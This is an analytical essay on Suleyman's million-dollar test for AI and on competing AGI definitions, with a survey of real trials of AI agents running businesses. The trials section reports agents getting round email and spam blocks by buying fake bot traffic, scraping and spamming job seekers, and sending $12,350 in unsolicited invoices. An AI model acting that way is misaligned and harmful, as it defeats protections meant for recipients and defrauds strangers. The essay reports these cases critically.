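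Truth Terminal multiplied its money by more than 20, but it does not meet the 2023 rules. It started with half the required sum, and it did not design a product, deal with a manufacturer or sell anything in a shop. The million was also the market value of its holdings, and selling a large amount of a joke currency can lower the price before the sale is complete. Metatrends also does not consider how many other agents promoted currencies that failed.

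### How often luck would succeed

A gamble is fair if the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. Someone who starts with $100,000 and makes only fair gambles can therefore expect to finish with $100,000 on average, whatever the strategy. If *p* is the probability of finishing with at least $1 million, that outcome alone contributes at least *p* × $1 million to the average. The other outcomes can't be worth less than zero, so

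*p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, and *p* ≤ 10%.

A gambler gets the full 10% chance by stopping at exactly $1 million or at nothing. The simplest way is to stake everything on a single bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying ten times the stake. The chance is lower at a casino, because the casino keeps some of the money. It can be slightly higher on the stock market, because stocks tend to rise over time, but the difference over a few months is small.

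An agent with no business sense could thus pass about one time in ten, as long as the rules let it gamble. Luck also affects product sales. One commenter on the Language Log post asked how many failed products the AI is allowed before its one hit, and pointed out that almost all novelty gifts fail but a fashionable one can earn a fortune. Nobody knows whether a randomly chosen product has a better or worse chance than 10%, but 10% is a useful baseline.

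If 20 unskilled agents each try once, with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At least one therefore succeeds about 88% of the time. If a company ran 20 agents and announced only one that succeeded, the announcement would be almost no evidence of skill.

Repeated successes are much harder to explain by luck. The table compares unskilled agents with skilled ones that succeed half the time.

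| Result | Chance with unskilled agents | Chance with skilled agents | How many times likelier with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single announced attempt | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| At least one success in 20 attempts | 88% | Over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| At least five successes in ten attempts | 0.2% | 62% | About 380 |

Five successes in ten announced attempts would therefore be strong evidence of skill, provided the attempts were independent. If ten copies of one agent all bought the same cryptocurrency, they would make or lose money together, and their ten results would provide little more evidence than one. An examiner could reduce this problem by giving each copy a different kind of product and starting the copies at different times.

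Ten attempts would need $1 million in starting money, a small sum for a large AI company, though the agents might lose some of it. But as Suleyman worded it, the test doesn't require repetition. In the interview with Diamandis he asked what would be "the first model to make a million dollars", and when many models compete, the first to succeed has often been lucky.

### Whether a pass is necessary or sufficient

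Passing the test can't be necessary for general intelligence, because few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months. Hackaday also joked that most people aren't intelligent by this measure. Language Log adds that many capable people would not want to try the test, and one of its commenters thought that Einstein would have failed.

Passing the test also does not seem necessary for ACI if ACI means achieving complex goals with little oversight. Language Log suggests that people in other fields might prefer to test an AI by having it manage a lawsuit, run and publish a psychology experiment, or oversee a house renovation. An agent could do all of these well without knowing which products will sell. In the book, however, the "middle layer" begins when an AI passes the test, so such an agent would have ACI by the general definition but not by the test.

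Bhaskar and Suleyman treat passing the test as sufficient, writing that an AI that can make $1 million on the internet by itself "is an ACI". Under a literal reading of the January 2026 question, a program that could only trade would then qualify as an ACI. The requirement to sell a product on a retail website excludes that program, but a developer could still train an agent on thousands of simulated online shops. Such an agent might pass without being able to run anything except an online shop.

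Suleyman's later remarks widen the gap between the test and the definition. According to *Moonshots EP 216*, he expects scientific discovery to be harder for AI than the money test. He argues that businesses have plenty of records for a system to learn from and people to correct it, while science requires new knowledge. Yet he and Bhaskar had included designing cancer drugs among the things ACI would do, along with running hospitals and planning invasions. If he is right about science, an agent could pass the test and still be unable to do some of the work he expected of ACI.

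### Profit as a measure

Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the 'New Turing Test' to Be Based on How ...* accuses Suleyman of reducing intelligence to the ability to "rake in cash". It argues that an AI might design a product that sells but is neither good nor helpful to anyone. A commenter on Language Log found it dispiriting that the new test for AI should be whether it can turn a profit.

These are fair objections to a test of intelligence. An agent's profit depends on its product and its negotiating, but also on the economy, the competition and current fashions. Two identical agents could earn very different amounts if one started selling umbrellas before a wet summer and the other before a dry one.

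Suleyman's defence, set out in his July 2023 essay, is that the test is meant to find out whether a machine can have a meaningful effect on the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such". Some critics were responding to an earlier description. In June, Business Insider (2023) had written that the test "measures human-like intelligence", and Fortune that it would require the reasoning that makes human intelligence unique.

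Kenny Easwaran, another Language Log commenter, makes the best case for the test. He writes that anyone or anything that can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million will quickly amass a lot of wealth and power. An agent that did it every six months and reinvested the money would have $1 billion after two years. It would run out of lamp customers long before then, but an AI that came anywhere near that sum would matter a great deal, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

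Easwaran's argument depends on the word "reliably", which Suleyman's versions of the test leave out. Without it, the test has serious faults even as a measure of effects on the world. Money can change hands without anyone producing anything. If an agent sells a joke cryptocurrency just before its price collapses, the buyers lose roughly what the agent gains. An AI can also change the economy without running a business by itself, for example by helping millions of employees write software or reports.

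The test would become less useful if Suleyman's Davos forecast came true. Once capable agents were cheap and widely available, many sellers would use them to compete for the same customers, pushing prices down towards costs. Hardly any agent could then make ten times its money, even if all of them were better at business than the first one to pass.

The tenfold return is also a strange threshold. An agent that turns $100,000 into $1 million in one attempt out of ten and loses everything in the other nine could pass, even though it only breaks even on average. One that turns $100,000 into $130,000 every time would never pass, though any investor would prefer it.

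## Whether AI agents can make money on their own

Since 2025, companies and hobbyists have been giving AI agents real money and telling them to make more of it. Most of the published budgets were a few hundred dollars or less, compared with the $100,000 in Suleyman's test. The trials were planned to last from a day to several months. After many changes to its software, one agent ran a small shop with few loss-making weeks. Most of the others had made no sales at the last count.

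### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran the shop for about a month. It decided what to stock and what to charge, and it dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that people at Andon Labs did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge, for an hourly fee, and that Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

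Claudius lost money, although it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking costs, and its worst loss came from a large purchase of metal cubes that it priced below what it had paid. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

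That last mistake fits Suleyman's 2023 view that agents still lacked a reliable memory. The shop's full record was too long for the model's context window, so Claudius had to work from notes. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial challenges.

For the second phase, Anthropic ran Claudius on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and improved its tools. It could now always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. The models and tools changed together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

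Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, but this was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, noted that the shop had reached $2,649.20, and miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55. At $15,000 a quarter, the shop would need almost 17 years to reach $1 million in total sales.

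The shop's customers worked in the same building and already knew about it, an advantage that a new retailer lacks. They were also unusually difficult, since many of them enjoyed tricking the agent into giving things away. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, approved every purchase and rescued Claudius from bad deals. The second phase is fairly good evidence that an agent can handle the routine decisions of a small shop with this kind of support, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could find customers.

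### What a simulated shop leaves out

Before the office shop opened, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine business. *Can an AI Really Run a Business?*, by Koi Hub Agent, describes the original version, in which an agent starts with $500 in virtual money, pays $2 a day in rent, and has 365 simulated days to make a profit. It has to find suppliers, buy stock and set prices. These tasks aren't hard on any one day, but the agent must keep doing them sensibly for a year.

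The second version adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business five times, and its main score is the average. A lucky run therefore matters less than in Suleyman's test, which a model can pass with one successful attempt. Running a real business for a year five times would take far more money and time than repeating the simulation.

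A simulation has to supply the customers, however, and that removes much of the difficulty of starting a business. Simulated shoppers turn up at the machine without seeing an advertisement or reading a review. The agent doesn't have to prove its identity to a bank, and no spam filter blocks its messages to suppliers. An agent that manages stock and prices well enough to make a steady profit in the simulation could therefore still earn nothing outside it. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out the problem of finding customers, because it gives agents projects that a client has already ordered.

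### Two experiments by Bottleneck Labs

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol a computer, an email address, $350, and a working iPhone app called GutCheck, which had 61 users. The company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that after 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left.

The agent made sensible changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote it. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for new products, and login errors kept it from setting up ads with Apple and Meta. It asked the founder of a patient support group for permission to mention the app on the group's forum. He agreed, but a bot check stopped the agent from posting, so it asked him to post for it, and he did.

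The agent spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers and set up the campaign so that they had an incentive to buy the app. In effect, Bottleneck Labs was paying for its own sales. The agent also sent many emails to existing users and changed the price six times, ending at zero.

Some of these failures were the experimenters' fault. A virtual card didn't work because the banking service was broken, and they had not tested it properly. Whether making the app free was a mistake depends on the agent's instructions, and accounts of those differ. Bottleneck Labs says it told the agent to "grow this business as much as possible", and making an app free is a reasonable way to gain users. But Alex Reibman, who announced the experiment, wrote in a post that the instruction was to make as much money as possible, and a price of zero makes little sense for that goal. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise*,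 a French article that reproduces the post, questions the company's headline claim of a $447 loss, since the balances show a loss of $99.50. The other $347.50 may be the cost of running the model.

The company then repeated the experiment without an existing product, using seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Meta's Muse 1.2. Each agent had $300, its own computer, a payment account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports combined revenue of $0, excluding $5 that Grok's agent paid itself.

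The agents easily came up with services to sell. Qwen's agent sold checks of software projects, Grok's sold rewritten CVs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German press account, reports that the GPT-5.6 agent spent $58 on advertising and got 48 visitors and one unpaid order for $19. Bottleneck Labs counts fewer visitors than that for all seven agents combined, so most of the 48 were probably bots. Muse's agent also offered a CV service. When spam filters blocked its emails, it ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free trial of a service that sells bot traffic.

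Nearly all the agents also chose to pause for most of the time they had. Muse's agent was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row.

Bottleneck Labs benefits from striking results. Its headline leads with the fake invoices and spam, and it invites readers to subscribe for news of the next experiment. But it has also published full records of the agents' actions, which readers can download and check. Its main finding, that nobody bought anything, seems unlikely to be exaggerated, especially since smaller trials have had similar results.

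### Smaller budgets and longer trials

Running Unattended, a public trial that began in late September 2026, gave an agent called Tally $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 in revenue. Tally's owner opened the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and mostly left it alone. The trial's *A business with nobody at the desk* lists rules against spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human. The target is 100 times the budget, a much larger multiple than Suleyman's, though it is for revenue rather than profit.

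By day 15, Tally had neither earned nor spent any money. It had switched from selling guides and tools for people who build agents to selling visual effects for video games, and had made and tested two collections in three days. According to Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026), the site had 61 visitors that week, two of whom opened a checkout page but didn't pay. Tally tried to register with an online shop to sell the effects, but the shop blocked the attempt. Tally's owner had not answered its messages since day 2. With 45 days left until 26 November, Tally forecast revenue of between $0 and $500.

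These figures come from the agent itself, which writes the site's reports. The reports do describe mistakes that a promoter would probably leave out. For example, Tally ended most of its work sessions after about four minutes instead of the planned hour, usually because it was waiting for its owner. It also mentions another AI-run business that reported no revenue after about 200 days, which suggests that more time alone is not enough.

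Seven other agents began a 12-week contest with $100 each. *AI Startup Race Week 1* reports that in the first week they built 764 web pages and earned nothing. One agent, running on Gemini, wrote 412 blog posts. A single agent had all 12 of the contest's real users.

Operation Talon's owner reported $29 in revenue by day nine from 21 digital products, without any advertising. The owner had spent about $200 on a Claude subscription. The first product to sell was a how-to guide. The owner concluded that the difficulty was reaching customers, not making products.

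The software developer Julien Danjou came to the same conclusion after an agent emailed him about a tool for checking changes to code. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, he says he found the email thoughtful and kept up the conversation after learning that the sender was an AI. The tool had no customers after a week on sale. In his view, software companies depend on trust, knowledge of their field and ways of reaching buyers, which a new agent doesn't have. He thinks the difficulty of writing software never protected these companies.

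Defences against automated accounts and the lack of a reputation explain much of the difference between simulated and real shops. Websites use identity checks and bot detectors to keep automated accounts out, and email providers limit how many messages a new sender can send. A legitimate agent looks much like the programs these defences are meant to stop. New business owners also lack a reputation, but they can show identification, phone a supplier or ask a friend to be the first customer.

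### Spam, false invoices and the law

Several agents that couldn't reach customers through ordinary channels used whatever they still controlled. Grok's agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the technology forum Hacker News and sent them advertisements. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three a day.

After its email service stopped Qwen's agent from sending more messages, the agent bought a subscription to another service and sent 113 more. When that account was blocked too, it began reaching people through the payment company Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a seller issues an invoice. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had not ordered anything. Grok's agent used the same method to bill another $81. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices and stopped both agents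 before their 72 hours were up.

These invoices show why it matters that Suleyman's 2026 wording includes "legally". The invoices from Qwen's agent averaged $247. If a dozen of the 50 recipients had paid, perhaps because they mistook the invoice for a real bill, the agent would have had more than ten times its starting money. A test that measured only the bank balance would count that as success. Billing strangers for work they didn't order could be fraud, and an examiner would have to read the invoices to find out.

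The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, and decided that the invoices were legitimate because the recipients had already received a free report. It treated the limit on its emails as a technical fault to get around, although the limit existed to protect recipients. According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs sees this as evidence that current models are misaligned, meaning they pursue a goal in ways their users or society would not accept.

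The set-up probably contributed, because the agents had three days, a single instruction to make money, and few other ways to reach anyone. Tally had explicit rules against spam and false identities, and its reports describe no mass emailing, though it made no money either. The comparison is only suggestive, because the trials also differed in length and tools.

Agents outside experiments can face similar pressure. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, September 2026) reported that agents from a company called iLands were doing useless work for strangers and then asking for money. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) explains that the agents needed income to buy tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. Its writer had received about six of their messages in two days. An agent that must cover its own running costs has a reason to keep emailing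 people, since each extra email costs it almost nothing.

An agent under no pressure can also break the law because it doesn't know the rules. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Few human shopkeepers would know about the onion law, but most would know about the minimum wage. A person stepped in both times, and an examiner would have to count that as more than minimal help.

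### How far the trials are from Suleyman's test

The table compares the best-documented trials with the test.

| Trial | Model or agent | Starting money | Length | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not published | About a month | Restocking and wholesale supply | Loss |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Not published | Several months | Deliveries, approval of purchases, help with bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
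| Bottleneck Labs, first experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | A finished app and most accounts | No new revenue |
| Bottleneck Labs, second experiment | Seven models | $300 each | 72 hours, with two agents stopped early | Accounts, and staff who cancelled the invoices | No revenue |
| Running Unattended | Tally | $100 | 60 days | Accounts and a prepaid card | No revenue by day 15 |
| Suleyman's test | Any | $100,000 | "A few months" in the 2023 version | Legal formalities and perhaps some approvals | $1 million needed to pass |

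Suleyman's agent would start with more than 300 times as much money as each of the seven agents, and would have at least 20 times as long if "a few months" means two or more. A factory could hardly make a new product and ship it to buyers in three days, so the seven agents had too little time to attempt the business he described. To multiply its money by ten in 72 hours, an agent would have to more than double it every day. Bottleneck Labs also didn't give the same task to people. Many capable people would fail to make a sale in three days with $300 and no existing customers.

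A larger budget might not have helped these agents much. The seven spent only $359.80 of their combined $2,100, or about 17%, and Tally spent none of its $100 in two weeks. They could have afforded more advertising, but often couldn't open the necessary accounts or decide what was worth buying. With $100,000, an agent could pay an advertising agency to do some of this work, or order from manufacturers that don't accept small orders, but a $300 trial can't show whether it would choose well.

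Running costs matter more in a longer trial. According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs paid $2,833.35 for the seven models' computing. That is about $405 per agent, more than each one started with. At the same rate, six months of computing would cost roughly $25,000 per agent. An agent that had to pay for this itself would use up a quarter of Suleyman's $100,000 before buying any stock.

Jucan (2026), in *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere*, reports that in July a Silicon Valley startup offered $1 million for a business to put under an AI chief executive. The agent would begin with customers and a reputation, so its results would show whether it could manage a company but not whether it could start one.

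The agents tested so far have not passed Suleyman's test, though their results don't show that current models would fail it. Bottleneck Labs' agents ran in July and August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model might do better. But none of the agents made a tenfold return, and nearly all failed to get even one paying customer, which any version of the test requires.

The evidence also doesn't support calling the tested models ACI. In Suleyman's book, ACI begins when a system passes the money test, and none of these agents did. Truth Terminal's joke cryptocurrency didn't meet the test's original rules either. Several agents partly met the book's general definition, achieving complex goals with minimal oversight, because they designed, built and launched working software with hardly any help, which is a complex task by most standards. But they usually failed to earn money, and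 the most successful one relied on people to approve its purchases and correct its mistakes. Bottleneck Labs had to stop two of its seven agents within three days because of what they were doing to strangers, which is hard to reconcile with "minimal oversight".

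## Other replacements for the term, and the case for dropping it

ACI is one of several terms proposed to replace AGI. Some of the others set a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, some set a lower one, and a few measures involve no claim about generality.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was deciding how the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, should approach the risks of advanced AI. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy stressed in a later note that this is a far larger change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology".

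As a funder, Karnofsky wanted to know how many people a technology would affect, and how deeply. For that purpose it didn't matter whether a machine resembled a human mind. A system that could only read papers and design experiments might count if it sped up science enough, and so might one that made mass surveillance cheap. He therefore intended the term to be less restrictive than AGI.

People can apply the rough definition only in hindsight, since they have to live through a revolution before they can compare it with earlier ones. Two of the three parts of Karnofsky's more detailed version have the same problem. They concern AI that drives such a transition directly or develops the technology that does. An examiner could check the remaining part in advance. It requires AI that can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of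 the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.

The threshold is based on the jobs and wages of 2016, so it avoids a weakness of OpenAI's charter, whose threshold rises as automation makes some work cheaper. A system without a robot body might meet the wage threshold but not the jobs threshold, since office work tends to pay more than farming, building or cleaning. Karnofsky calls the detailed version "far from precise".

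### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but they have defined it in different ways. In a 2014 survey that Karnofsky discusses, it meant a system that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) says it is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The later definition is stricter because it covers every task and requires machines to outperform people rather than match them. A machine that performs surgery as well as a surgeon but costs more would not meet it.

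Survey organisers need a milestone they can describe in a sentence and reuse. The research group AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly the same since 2016 so that people can compare the answers over time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

A single task that people still do better is enough to show that machines have not met the definition. Proving that they have is almost impossible, because it would require checking every task. Also, because the definition uses the plural "machines", a million narrow machines, one for each task, would meet it without any of them being general.

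### Powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, finds the term AGI imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he prefers "powerful AI", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. Such a model can do anything a person working remotely can do at a computer, and can spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

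An examiner could check the speed and the number of copies, but both depend on how many chips the owner has, so the same model might stop qualifying during a chip shortage. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" comes with no procedure for testing it. A laureate wins the prize for work in one field and may be an ordinary programmer, so a system that met this standard in most fields would have a broader range of expertise than any actual laureate.

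Amodei's forecasts don't always use this definition. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". This sets a lower bar than comparison with Nobel laureates but covers more activities. A system could therefore meet the essay's definition but not the Davos one, for instance because it couldn't cook.

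### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is one of the researchers who think "general" is the wrong word even for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made humans good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. For example, an ordinary computer program easily beats Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history.

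Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to this argument in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

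They want a definition that is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject seven entries in a table of earlier definitions for failing at least one of these conditions. They consider comparisons with a well-educated adult inconsistent because human abilities aren't general. OpenAI's charter appears twice in the table, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.

The charge of infeasibility is weaker. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats the others when every possible problem counts equally. Most of those problems contain no learnable pattern. The Legg–Hutter formula gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The formula also ranks agents without requiring any of them to excel everywhere.

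Their replacement term, superhuman adaptable intelligence, describes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they don't want human performance to be the benchmark for progress.

Speed of learning is a sensible thing to measure, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify how fast a system must learn. A robot that took ten years to become the world's best at folding shirts might therefore qualify. They also don't specify what makes a task useful, and an examiner would still have to choose which skills to test. They find much the same gaps in other definitions.

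They also argue that the best AI for folding proteins won't be the best AI for folding laundry, because specialists outperform generalists given the same resources. If a general model were best at both, they would expect it to contain specialised parts, which makes their claim about specialists hard to refute.

### Artificial adaptive intelligence

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published book, places another stage between narrow and general AI, but measures it by how much human adjustment a system needs. Before a model can learn a task, engineers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as how much to change the model after each mistake. An ideal adaptive system would perform about as well as a specialised one on any new task without engineers choosing these settings.

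Kriuk's reason is that larger models have not reduced the amount of human work behind them. They cover more tasks, but somebody still has to choose the training data, write the prompts and retrain the model when conditions change. The book measures progress with an "adaptivity index":

α = (1 − *h* ÷ *h*_max) × ρ

Here *h* is the number of settings people have to choose for a typical task, *h*_max is the number for a specialised system tuned by hand, and ρ is the new system's performance as a share of the specialised system's. If the specialised system has 50 settings, and the new one has five and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855.

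A pocket calculator would score a perfect 1 on a set of arithmetic problems, because nobody has to adjust it and its answers are right. Kriuk's full definition excludes the calculator by requiring a system to reconfigure itself for each task, but the index omits that requirement. Kriuk calls the index crude, admits that developers could game it by hiding their choices in constants fixed in advance, and says that no system without such constants exists yet. The index could help a company estimate how much engineering a system will save, but it would be of little help in judging whether the system could do a doctor's job.

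### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, rather than whether the model is generally intelligent. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

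This measure has a clear unit and reference class. It can settle disagreements about how fast models are improving at this kind of work, and it makes forecasts easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports its panel's spring 2026 predictions of when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half.

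The measure has begun to fail because METR has too few long tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. Extending the scale would mean finding tasks that take weeks and paying skilled people to do them.

Researchers who want to know about longer projects therefore have to extrapolate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The date depends heavily on how fast the horizon is assumed to grow. Going from 16 hours to 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, takes five doublings. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days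 since 2019. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach 500 hours in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in late 2028 at the slower one.

Even an accurate time horizon would not show that a model is general, because the tasks used to measure it come mainly from one kind of work. A model that can program for a week might still be unable to run a shop for a day.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

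AI developers' safety frameworks also assess particular abilities separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. The company can decide when a model needs safeguards without knowing whether it is an AGI.

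Such thresholds work best when testers can observe the dangerous act, such as breaking into a well-defended network in a simulation, and less well for broad effects. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet this threshold. To apply the threshold, the company has to decide what counts as dramatic and estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI.

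As of November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Like most of the available figures, these measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research is going. If coding once took 40% of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would take 60% as long, so research would be only about 1.7 times as fast even though AI wrote all the code. The gain could be larger if AI also chose better experiments, or smaller if the researchers spent the saved time checking its work.

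The developer also sets the threshold, collects most of the evidence and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft did not trust each other with all three roles in their contract.

### How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasts of "human-level AI" differ by decades, partly because forecasters answer different questions. The survey figures from December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026.

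| Forecasters | When asked | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | By July 2026 | One system meets the four conditions for "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | By July 2026 | One system meets the four harder conditions for a "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
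| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

The dates 2047 and 2050 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the unconditional dates would be later.

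Differences in definition can't explain all of the 70-year range. The groups differ, and the researchers answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. Only about 10% of those invited responded, leaving 1,580 for the analysis, and the team that ran the survey thinks it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. New evidence also changes forecasts when the wording stays the same. The forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

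Comparing answers within one survey gives a better idea of how much the wording matters. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines would be able to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the wait.

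The 56-year gap between the answers to the two AI Impacts questions is harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. On a strict reading, the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may think of a long list of technical problems when asked about "every task", but also think of priests and nannies when asked about "every occupation".

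Under a weaker definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers polled, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but "a wide range" is easier to satisfy than "every mainly non-physical occupation".

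Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates what AI can do from what people use it for, which some forecasts confuse. It gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and then a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within another ten years. Someone who defines AGI by its abilities could therefore announce it a decade before someone who defines it by its effects on employment.

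Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so these results don't show whose forecast of its arrival is more accurate.

### The argument against AGI as a goal

If a forecast depends so heavily on the wording, researchers could stop using the term AGI and ask about each ability separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that even OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the term's usefulness, while his company continues to raise money on the promise of AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that better engineering can't make "human-level" precise, because the phrase compares a system with an unspecified group of people rather than describing a property of the system itself.

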